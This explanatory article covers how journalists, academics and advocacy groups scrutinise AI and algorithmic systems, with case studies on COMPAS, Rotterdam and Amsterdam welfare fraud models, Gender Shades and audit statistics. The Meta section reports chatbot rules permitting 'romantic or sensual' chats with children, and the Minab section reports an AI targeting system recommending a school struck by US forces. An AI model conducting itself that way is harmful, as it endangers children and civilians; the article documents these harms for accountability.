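# Outsider oversight of AI: how journalists, academics and advocacy groups expose harms, and why their findings seldom bind anyone

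## Who watches AI systems from outside, and the terms used

Outsider oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the scrutiny of AI systems by people who had no part in making them, chiefly journalists, university researchers and advocacy groups. The term also covers the institutions that various authors have proposed to support this work. The systems include chatbots, social media feeds, and the software that police forces use to search for faces, employers use to sort applicants and welfare offices use to look for fraud. Companies know more about their own systems than anyone else does, but where no law requires them to report harm, they have little incentive to do so. Admitting harm adds to their legal, financial and reputational exposure, as Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. Their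 study drew on a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, which is based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports. A collection compiled from such reports cannot show what share of all harms outsiders catch, but it gives some idea of how much of the public record they supply.

*The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), a study of police face recognition for the Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology, reported that two major face recognition companies did not test their algorithms for racial bias. Two years later, *Gender Shades*, by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial software for telling a person's sex from a photograph did poorly on Black women. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly tests face recognition software, had already published some comparisons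 between demographic groups. But it did not publish such results for software that searches a whole database for a face until *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which lists both outside studies among its motives.

### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider is a person or group that did not build the AI system in question, does not work under contract to its maker, and has not been directly harmed by it. Nobody is an outsider by profession, because the same person or group can be an outsider to one system and not to another. For example, a university laboratory that a company pays to test its chatbot is a contractor for that job, but may be an outsider to every other chatbot.

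Whistleblowers fail the first test, although a reporter who receives their leaked documents is still an outsider. Whistleblowers have seen internal documents and test results that outsiders can rarely get, and their employer can punish them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), whose title is the source of the term, recounts that Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It also cites reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

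Contracted auditors fail the second test, even when they work for a separate firm. A company that controls publication can manipulate a hired consultant's work. Raji and colleagues give the example of an audit that the consultancy ORCAA carried out for HireVue, which makes hiring software.

The third exclusion is affected users, who are by far the most numerous witnesses. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sift 5.7 million posts on the discussion site Reddit from January 2025 to June 2026. They kept 575,000 as describing harms from AI or distress about them, including privacy breaches by AI agents and grief over the loss of a discontinued AI companion. Two researchers checked a sample of 100 posts by hand and found that about three in ten of those the model had flagged did not concern AI harm. Rowe and colleagues treat the posts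 as noisy traces of experience. A user who writes such a post describes one case, whereas an outsider gathers many cases or tests the system directly. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that the public often fails to report harms. The Reddit posts are consistent with this, because a complaint to other users may not reach anyone with a duty to act on it.

The Reddit study's five authors all did the work at Google, which sells its own AI products, so under the definition they are outsiders to other companies' chatbots but insiders to Google's. The three exclusions don't cover a competitor's interest, so readers have to weigh that separately.

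Government inspectors are harder to classify because they meet all three conditions. An official of the US Food and Drug Administration who audits a medical AI tool did not build it, does not work for its maker and has not been harmed by it. Unlike a newspaper, though, the official has the legal power to keep the tool off the market. The definition therefore needs a fourth condition, that an outsider has no legal authority over the system's maker.

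NIST falls between the two. It is a government body, but it tests algorithms that developers submit and, as it said when announcing the 2019 results, not the finished commercial products. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) compared accuracy by sex, race, age and weight on police photographs. From 2017, NIST also reported demographic effects roughly every month for one-to-one matching, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Raji and colleagues' claim that NIST "failed to measure" demographic differences in its regular tests before *Gender Shades* is therefore too strong. The gap that remained until 2019 was in one-to-many search, where a false match can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

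The 2019 report also corrects how outsiders used *Gender Shades*. That study tested software that classifies faces by sex, but people widely cited it as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task. Grother and colleagues tested recognition itself, on 189 algorithms and 18.27 million government photographs, and found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The suspicion of bias in face recognition was therefore right, although the study most often cited for it had not tested it. Only an official body could confirm it on that scale, because no outsider could have assembled the visa and police photographs. The technology has since improved a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives an error rate of about one in 1,000 in NIST's evaluations, depending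 on conditions, with much lower accuracy on surveillance images.

### Audits and the parties who carry them out

An audit checks a system's behaviour against a stated expectation, standard or claim. If a vendor advertises that its software works equally well on everyone, an auditor can measure the error rate for each group to test that claim. Raji and colleagues stress how narrow this is. An audit need not cover the wider consequences of using the system, unlike an impact assessment, a more open-ended inquiry that the organisation responsible for the system usually carries out itself. Much outsider oversight involves no audit. Much of *The Perpetual Line-Up*, for instance, relied on records requests and interviews more than measurement to establish which police forces were using face recognition and under what rules.

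Auditors classify audits by who performs them, a convention from quality management. The international standards body, ISO (2025), uses this scheme in its draft guideline on auditing, which covers factories and offices of every kind. A first-party audit is an organisation's check on itself, a second-party audit is its check on an outside supplier, and third-party audits include those that lead to a certificate. Raji and colleagues apply the scheme to AI. A company's ethics team performs first-party audits. A city that buys software and tests it for bias, or hires somebody to test it, performs a second-party audit. Third-party audits are done by "ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically to conduct the audit", usually against a standard fixed beforehand. Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook hired in 2018 to assess how its entry into Myanmar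 affected human rights.

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, use the same three labels but define them differently. An auditor under contract to the developer is a second party, and a third party is any independent body with no such contract: researchers, journalists, law firms, regulators, non-governmental organisations, users and affected communities. The two papers therefore put the Myanmar assessment in different categories, although nobody disputes who hired whom.

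The distinction between internal and external oversight is more useful than the term "third party," which is ambiguous. Oversight is internal when the people doing it have a direct employment or contractual tie to the auditee (the company or agency whose system is being examined), and external when they have none. Raji and colleagues note that a consultant paid by the company might be called a third party and still not count as external.

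| Who examines the system | Raji and colleagues | Hartmann and colleagues | Oversight | Outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own ethics team | First party | First party | Internal | No |
| A consultancy that the company engages | Third party | Second party | Internal | No |
| A regulator with powers of inspection | Third party | Third party | External | No |
| A newspaper or university team acting on its own | Not conventionally an audit | Third party | External | Yes |

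The sharpest disagreement is in the last row. Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and non-profits with critical discoveries about AI systems, but note that people do not usually regard such work as auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) takes the same view because it defines an audit as requiring formal access to the system and ending in a definite result, such as a pass or a fail, on which others can act. It calls work without adequate access a "critical third-party audit", a term borrowed from Metcalf and co-authors.

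An older usage supports calling outsiders' work auditing. Hartmann and colleagues recall that government economists developed the first audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing, and that social scientists later took them up as field experiments. Asking landlords to cooperate would have defeated the purpose. By that standard, a university team that sends test photographs to a commercial service is fully an auditor, and "outside audit" is a fair name for its work. The choice of word can have practical effects, because a law that opens company data to auditors gives a newspaper no access if lawmakers don't think of newspapers as auditing.

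Loose terms also help companies that want to appear well scrutinised. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to AI audits, surveyed 152 of the people and interviewed 10 industry leaders. They warn that without widely used standards, anyone's claim to have audited a system is difficult to verify and may itself cause harm. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group. As Raji and colleagues observe, the claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had obtained its photographs.

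### Two hard cases

Buolamwini is a Black woman, and the software in *Gender Shades* did poorly on Black women, but she still counts as an outsider because belonging to a group that a system fails is not in itself direct harm. If it were, voters who study election misinformation and social media users who study feeds would not be outsiders either. It is better to judge by what the finding is based on and what the researcher stands to gain from it. *Gender Shades* used other people's photographs, run through services open to the public, and anyone with the same pictures could have repeated it. Her own experience may have helped her see where to look, which is an advantage because Raji and colleagues find that internal auditors tend to neglect the concerns of people who are affected by a system but are not its customers. If the police had arrested her on a false match, she would have had a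 claim of her own to pursue, and her account of the arrest would have been a victim's evidence.

Hartmann and colleagues avoid this difficulty by counting affected communities as third parties. Their category therefore includes both a person seeking compensation and a laboratory with no stake in the result. Having a stake does not make a source less truthful, but a court or regulator will want to know whether the source has one.

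If a company invites a non-profit to evaluate its model but doesn't pay it, the non-profit is under less pressure, but the company still chooses the evaluator and may well ask it to sign an agreement first. One known failure of auditing in other fields, according to Raji and colleagues, is that auditees could keep findings behind a non-disclosure agreement and share only what suited them. They define oversight as internal if there is a direct contractual tie, even an unpaid one. The invited non-profit is therefore best classed as a contracted auditor for that piece of work, though such arrangements at AI companies vary a good deal.

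A contract with the company disqualifies someone as an outsider only if it governs the examination. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service, as every account holder does, doesn't make someone the company's auditor. Help from the company doesn't automatically disqualify an outsider either, and Hartmann and colleagues allow for cooperation in audits by researchers and civil society. If the same non-profit later chose its own question, tested the public version of the model and published without asking permission, it would be an outsider again, even if the company's engineers had answered its emails.

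### Formal governance

Formal governance means regulators, courts and legislatures, and the legally binding duties they impose on those who make or use AI systems. Police face recognition in the United States had very little formal governance in 2016. When *The Perpetual Line-Up* appeared, The Intercept quoted Clare Garvie as saying that, with few exceptions, no laws governed police use of the technology and no standards ensured its accuracy.

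Its main instruments are investigations, fines, lawsuits, product bans and new laws. In an investigation, a regulator or legislative committee can demand documents and testimony that an outsider could only request. A fine punishes a breach of an existing rule. In a lawsuit, a judge rules on a particular claim and can award damages or order a change in conduct, but the claimant must be legally entitled to sue. A ban takes a product off the market or forbids some uses of it. New laws create new duties. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits every year.

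Raji and colleagues list successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and regulatory action among the results of outside findings. They also list voluntary moratoriums, which differ because a company that chooses to suspend sales can resume them when it likes. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy documents, proposes a practical way to tell binding measures from voluntary ones, which is to name the statute, rule, budget line or contract clause that will enforce each recommendation and say who can invoke it. North Carolina's AI roadmap gives all 25 of its recommendations an owner and a date, and the study treats naming the enforcing instrument as the next step. Across the seven harms the study examined, enforcement reached the offenders who misused AI, while developers and the agencies that deployed it faced only recommendations.

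## Investigations by journalists

Reporters have no legal power to demand answers, so a reporter who suspects that an AI system is doing harm has to build the case from public records, leaked papers, tests and interviews. Often the first step is to find out that the system exists, which government contracts can reveal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that relies on the same records laws as reporters, obtained some agencies' contracts with Pondera Solutions, which sells software for detecting benefits fraud. The contracts listed tests of the software that Pondera had to deliver, so EPIC knew what to request next. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, recounts that the agencies then stonewalled or said the results were confidential. Many other agencies never replied to EPIC, which is illegal.

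What reporters can test depends on what they obtain through requests and leaks. If they have a system's formula, they can see which facts about a person raise the score. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *AI Accountability Reporting Guide* cites the Spanish newspaper El Confidencial, which obtained the formula that Catalan prisons use to predict who will commit a future crime. Without a formula, reporters collect the system's outputs. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism gathered thousands of price quotes from the ride-hailing app Grab and found that the app always added a surcharge meant for hours of heavy traffic.

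Interviews with affected people show how an error harms them, and can expose faults that a tester would not think to look for. In India, the reporter Hera Rizwan found that a face recognition app for handing out emergency food rations failed to recognise some pregnant and nursing women, because they no longer looked like the years-old photographs in government files.

Before publishing, the reporter asks the company or agency to respond to the findings. A reply can correct a mistake or confirm that a document is genuine, but the company or agency doesn't have to give one. Grab replied that it had cooperated with the transport regulator's inquiry, which does not settle whether the surcharge was constant. The Indian ministry did not respond to Rizwan.

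### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The US Attorney General had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study such scores for bias, and ProPublica took up the question after the commission did not. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, gave the reporters the basics of its formula but kept the calculations secret, so the reporters had to judge the score by its results.

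ProPublica's reporters chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. They requested records from the sheriff's office and received scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people, then kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website. When they checked 400 random cases, they found errors in 3.75 percent. They then counted how many people were arrested again within two years, the period Northpointe used.

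COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They compared these predictions with what happened for the 7,214 people in this part of the study. The table gives their counts for black and white defendants and the resulting rates.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
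| Reoffended, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased against black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated medium or high risk, which is a false positive. White defendants had a higher false negative rate, meaning that those who did reoffend were more likely to have been rated low risk.

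Northpointe responded by citing the positive predictive value, the share of people with a medium or high rating who went on to reoffend. This was about the same for both groups, so a rating meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

### Why both sides were right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two results do not conflict. They are linked by an identity:

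FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

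In ProPublica's data p was 51.4 percent for black defendants and 39.4 percent for white defendants. With the other published figures, the identity gives:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

If COMPAS had had the overall positive predictive value of 61 percent and the overall false negative rate of 37.4 percent for each group, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 and 26 percent, purely because the reoffending rate, p, differs between the groups. As long as it does, no imperfect score can equalise all three measures, wherever the cut-off between low and medium is set.

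Statistics therefore could not determine which side had chosen the right measure. Chouldechova's analysis gives a reason to care about false positives. If a high rating brings a harsher penalty, some people who would never have reoffended are punished more harshly because of the error. If that penalty were 12 months longer, then with Broward's error rates, black defendants who did not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who did not reoffend. But a judge who sees a score of 7 has good reason to want it to mean the same risk for everyone. The value of p is also open to question because it counts arrests, so heavier policing of one group would raise that group's p.

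ProPublica published its data, which allowed others to find a mistake in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended, so the data included 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and changes the positive predictive values. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive rates depend only on people who did not reoffend and so stay exactly the same, while the false negative rates barely change.

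The two sides had no agreed standard, and each used its own. If Florida law or the county's contract had limited the gap in false positive rates, the same table would have been evidence of a breach. Without such a limit, it started an argument about fairness, which Chouldechova calls "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, and its partners made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries so that they could examine a scoring system from the inside (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Only Rotterdam handed over a working model. The city had used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-ranked people, and investigators counted toothbrushes in some of their homes.

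Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how they got the material. The city first released the code and a list of the 315 inputs, then released the model itself after about a year of negotiation. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. The reporters found the data in the charts' source code, without names or addresses. The city confirmed that it had released the data by accident and asked them to delete it. They kept it until publication on the advice of privacy experts and media lawyers.

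The reporters tested how a single characteristic affected the score by making two copies of the data, changing everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and running both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth, which the reporters treated as high risk. In the same test for language, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. When the reporters combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in it as a single Dutch man.

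The reporters could not calculate error rates, such as the false positive rates ProPublica had found for Broward, because Rotterdam withheld the records of who had committed fraud. Some of the differences in their figures might reflect real differences in fraud, or past investigations that had concentrated on certain groups. The training data had a clearer defect, which does not depend on how fairness is defined. It included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, yet age influenced the score more than any other factor.

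Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions, but it had already stopped using the model. According to WIRED's version of the story, carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after criticism from government-backed auditors. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) says the city discontinued it in 2023, after the Lighthouse report. The city's own account supports the earlier date, so official auditors had already helped to stop the system when the reporters publicly explained what was wrong with it.

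Amsterdam was more open, and sent its documents and code as soon as Lighthouse asked about a similar model there. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing personal records, so it ran the reporters' tests on its own computers and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that the reporters had to trust the city's numbers, and that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

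Amsterdam had also decided beforehand that the share of people wrongly flagged should be equal across groups. Its first model failed that test because it was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens. The city adjusted the training data and tried again on real applications in the summer of 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also mostly led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer. The city shelved it that November. Officials could recognise the failure by a rule they had set themselves, which nobody in the COMPAS dispute could do.

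### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, described Reuters' source as a leaked copy. According to the Reuters text in Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

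Other newspapers had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. The document permitted some of this conduct, so Meta could not blame that part on a malfunction, though the document could not show how often such conversations took place. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. Meta declined to provide the revised version, so outsiders could not check the correction. It later announced limits on the chatbot characters open to teenagers, which The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports as "interim changes".

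Senator Josh Hawley announced a Senate subcommittee investigation the day after the Reuters report. Senator Edward Markey, who had already written to Meta about chatbots in 2023, sent the company a letter citing the report as evidence of disregard for child safety. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The Reuters report was probably not the only cause. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI at about the same time. The commission could demand the kind of internal records that Reuters could get only through a leak.

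### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, while a United Nations mission later reported 157. US forces were planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and targeting. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the system helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Reporters have been trying since to establish what part Maven played in the school strike.

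The defence secretary's office referred the question to US Central Command, which declined to comment during its investigation. Asked about a separate deadly strike, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

Early reports blamed Claude, the Anthropic AI model that ran inside Maven. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* later said that a chatbot had apparently not been decisive. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information, although satellite images showed the site had gained new walls and a separate entrance. A Los Angeles Times account, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, reported that an analyst had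 noticed changes at the site years earlier but others had missed the note.

In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it who attributed the strike to old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on Maven. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further in its headline, since AI was one of several causes the officials named and the Pentagon had published nothing. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

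Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed. These statements are all compatible with Bloomberg's account, because Maven could have worked as designed, proposed the school from an outdated record and left the decision to an officer who had no time to check it.

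It is still unclear whether people working without Maven would have caught the mistake. An investigator would need the system's logs and the record of who reviewed the target to answer that, and neither is public. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported the demand from Congress in July, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

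### Harms that reporters miss

Reporters tend to examine the systems they can access. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because of its records law, and Lighthouse focused its series on Rotterdam because the city was unusually forthcoming. Agencies that refused every request escaped that kind of scrutiny, and their systems may be worse. Editors also prefer striking stories. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, warn that a collection of incidents drawn mainly from the news may overrepresent high-profile cases and overlook less visible harms. For example, a welfare model that wrongly cuts thousands of payments by a few euros each could do a great deal of damage without attracting news coverage.

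Leaks can expose systems that no records law covers, but only when an insider is willing to take the risk. GIJN's *Chaos and Credibility* describes how the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call relied on six whistleblowers to report on Lavender, an AI program that the Israeli army used to select people in Gaza for bombing. Readers can't check such evidence by rerunning the analysis, as they can with ProPublica's, so they have to trust the reporter's judgement of the sources.

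Persistence does not make up for lacking the power to compel disclosure. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, wrongly denied benefits to tens of thousands of people and had an error rate of 93 percent. Feathers found that ten years after its launch, lawyers for its victims still did not fully know how it worked, and most of what they did know had come out through lawsuits. In 2021 more than 30 state legislators sponsored a bill to have an independent expert audit the system's code, but the bill never got out of committee.

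## Audits by academics without the company's help

Lighthouse Reports negotiated for about a year before Rotterdam released its model. University researchers often skip the negotiation and test a system from outside, with inputs they make or choose themselves. An outside audit is one that an outsider designs and runs, with or without the company's cooperation. Researchers who get no help can usually only send a system inputs and see its outputs, which is called black-box access.

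*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed adapting older field experiments on discrimination to online platforms. In a typical experiment, researchers write equally strong résumés, put a name such as Emily on some and Lakisha on others, and send them to real employers at random. If employers reply to Emily more often, the name is the likely cause, because nothing else differs systematically.

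The employers don't know they are taking part, and answering fake applicants wastes their time. Research ethics would normally forbid this, and Sandvig and colleagues argue that it is acceptable only when the question is important enough. They contrast it with a 2001 study in which a Columbia University business professor sent restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning to study their customer service. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued. Testing software wastes less of people's time, but fake accounts still put false data into a system that real people use.

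The older studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords or employers, without trying to judge any one of them. An audit of a search engine or a hiring tool usually produces findings about a single company, so Sandvig and colleagues expected companies to oppose such audits, especially those with something to hide.

### The main designs

The audit design closest to the résumé studies uses matched test inputs that are identical except for one trait, like the two copies of the Rotterdam data. When that trait is a name, the auditor does not know exactly what the name conveyed, since it may suggest social class or foreign birth as well as race. Invented résumés also do not show how many real applicants lose out, because real applicants differ in many ways at once.

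Some systems respond to a person's history as well as to a single request. Researchers test these with programs that pose as users, a method known as a sock puppet audit. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, tested housing sites with online profiles that each signalled a particular race or sex. Fake accounts let researchers study subjects that real users would rather not discuss, such as poverty or HIV status, while holding everything else constant. But a made-up history may not resemble a real one, and large numbers of fake accounts could change the behaviour that the researchers are trying to measure. Sandvig and colleagues preferred to pay real people to carry out the same steps, which costs more but carries less legal risk.

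Scraping means using a program to collect public pages in bulk. A journalist at The Atlantic requested Netflix's category pages one after another and found 76,897 narrowly defined film genres. Scraping works well for finding out what a site publishes, but it can break the site's terms of service, and it misses whatever the site shows only to particular users. It also gives no direct evidence of cause, because the researcher doesn't vary anything.

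Users can also donate their own data, for example by installing a browser extension that records what a platform shows them. Only this design captures what real people see in ordinary use. But volunteers are rarely typical of all users, and they differ from one another in many ways. If poorer volunteers see worse search results, the reason could be their income, their location or what they searched for. Few people will share records of their health or finances. Asking people to remember what they saw is even less reliable than recording it.

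Sandvig and colleagues also considered reading a system's code, which normally requires the company to disclose it, but they doubted that this would settle much. Reddit had published part of the code that ranks its posts, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. Some of them tried to find out by feeding data into the code and looking at the results, as outside auditors do.

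### How many tests an audit needs

Suppose that a hiring tool accepts 60 percent of one group's test profiles and 50 percent of another's. Whether that 10-point gap means anything depends on how many profiles the auditor sent. The standard error measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one set of profiles to the next:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of profiles. The 95 percent interval is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

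- With 100 profiles per group, SE = √(0.0024 + 0.0025) = 0.07, so the interval runs from about −4 to 24 points.
- With 1,000 profiles per group, SE = √(0.00024 + 0.00025) = 0.022, so the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points.

The smaller audit is inconclusive because its result is compatible with a very large gap, no gap, or even a slight preference for the other group. In the larger audit, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. An auditor needs nearly 400 profiles per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

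Matching can reduce that number considerably. The formula assumes that the two groups of profiles are unrelated, but an auditor can send each profile twice and change only the name. Suppose that the tool accepts 48 of 100 profiles under both names, 12 only under the first name, 2 only under the second, and 38 under neither. The acceptance rates are still 60 and 50 percent, but the standard error now depends on how often the two answers differ. With b = 0.12 and c = 0.02 as the shares of profiles accepted under only one name, it is √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n], or 0.036. The interval shrinks to about 3 to 17 points, which excludes zero, so 100 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference that 200 unrelated profiles could not.

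These intervals account only for chance in the choice of profiles. They don't correct for unrealistic profiles, and sending ten profiles 100 times each is not equivalent to sending 1,000 different ones. An auditor who tests 20 traits that make no difference should also expect about one to look significant by luck. Still, outsiders can usually send more queries without anyone's permission. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found in simulated audits that extra queries improved estimates of fairness gaps more than access to a model's internals did.

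### Face software and dark-skinned women

Before 2018, the photo collections researchers used to test face software contained few dark-skinned women. In one US government collection of 500 people, they made up 4.4 percent, while light-skinned men made up 59.4 percent. Software could fail badly on dark-skinned women and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore built a more balanced set for *Gender Shades*, using the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments had many women and whose populations differ widely in skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers grouped these into lighter and darker.

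In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through services that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold for telling a person's sex from a photograph. The table shows the percentage of faces each service got wrong.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
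| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The right-hand column shows the kind of figure a company might advertise, but it hides how unevenly the errors were distributed. Darker-skinned women were 21.3 percent of the benchmark but accounted for at least 61 percent of each service's errors. Chance can't explain a difference this large. The benchmark included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to estimate IBM's error rate for them to within about 6 percentage points.

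The portraits were not matched inputs, however, because the politicians differed in more than skin colour and the European parliaments tended to post sharper pictures than the African ones. To check whether picture quality explained the gap in error rates, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The services still got 23.8 to 36.0 percent of darker women wrong and made no mistakes on lighter women. That group included only about 27 lighter women, so the true error rate for them could have been as high as 10 percent, which is still less than half the lowest rate for darker women.

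The check makes picture quality an unlikely explanation, but it does not identify the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the software may have learned from too few examples of facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman that may be more common among people with darker skin. The companies didn't say what data they had trained the software on, so nobody outside could test this explanation. An engineer would need to know the cause to repair the software, though a customer could decide whether to buy it without knowing.

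### Did naming the companies make them improve?

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies' systems in August 2018 and added those of Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named. All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women, the group whose results improved most.

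| | Named in the first audit? | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Overall error at the named companies fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so they did not improve results for darker-skinned women by worsening them for everyone else. The figures also show that the problem could be fixed within months.

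It is harder to say whether publicity was the reason. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the first audit when they announced their new versions, and the biggest improvement was for the group the audit had singled out. Amazon, which had comparable resources, still had an error rate in 2018 close to those of IBM and Face++ a year earlier. The audit therefore probably had some effect.

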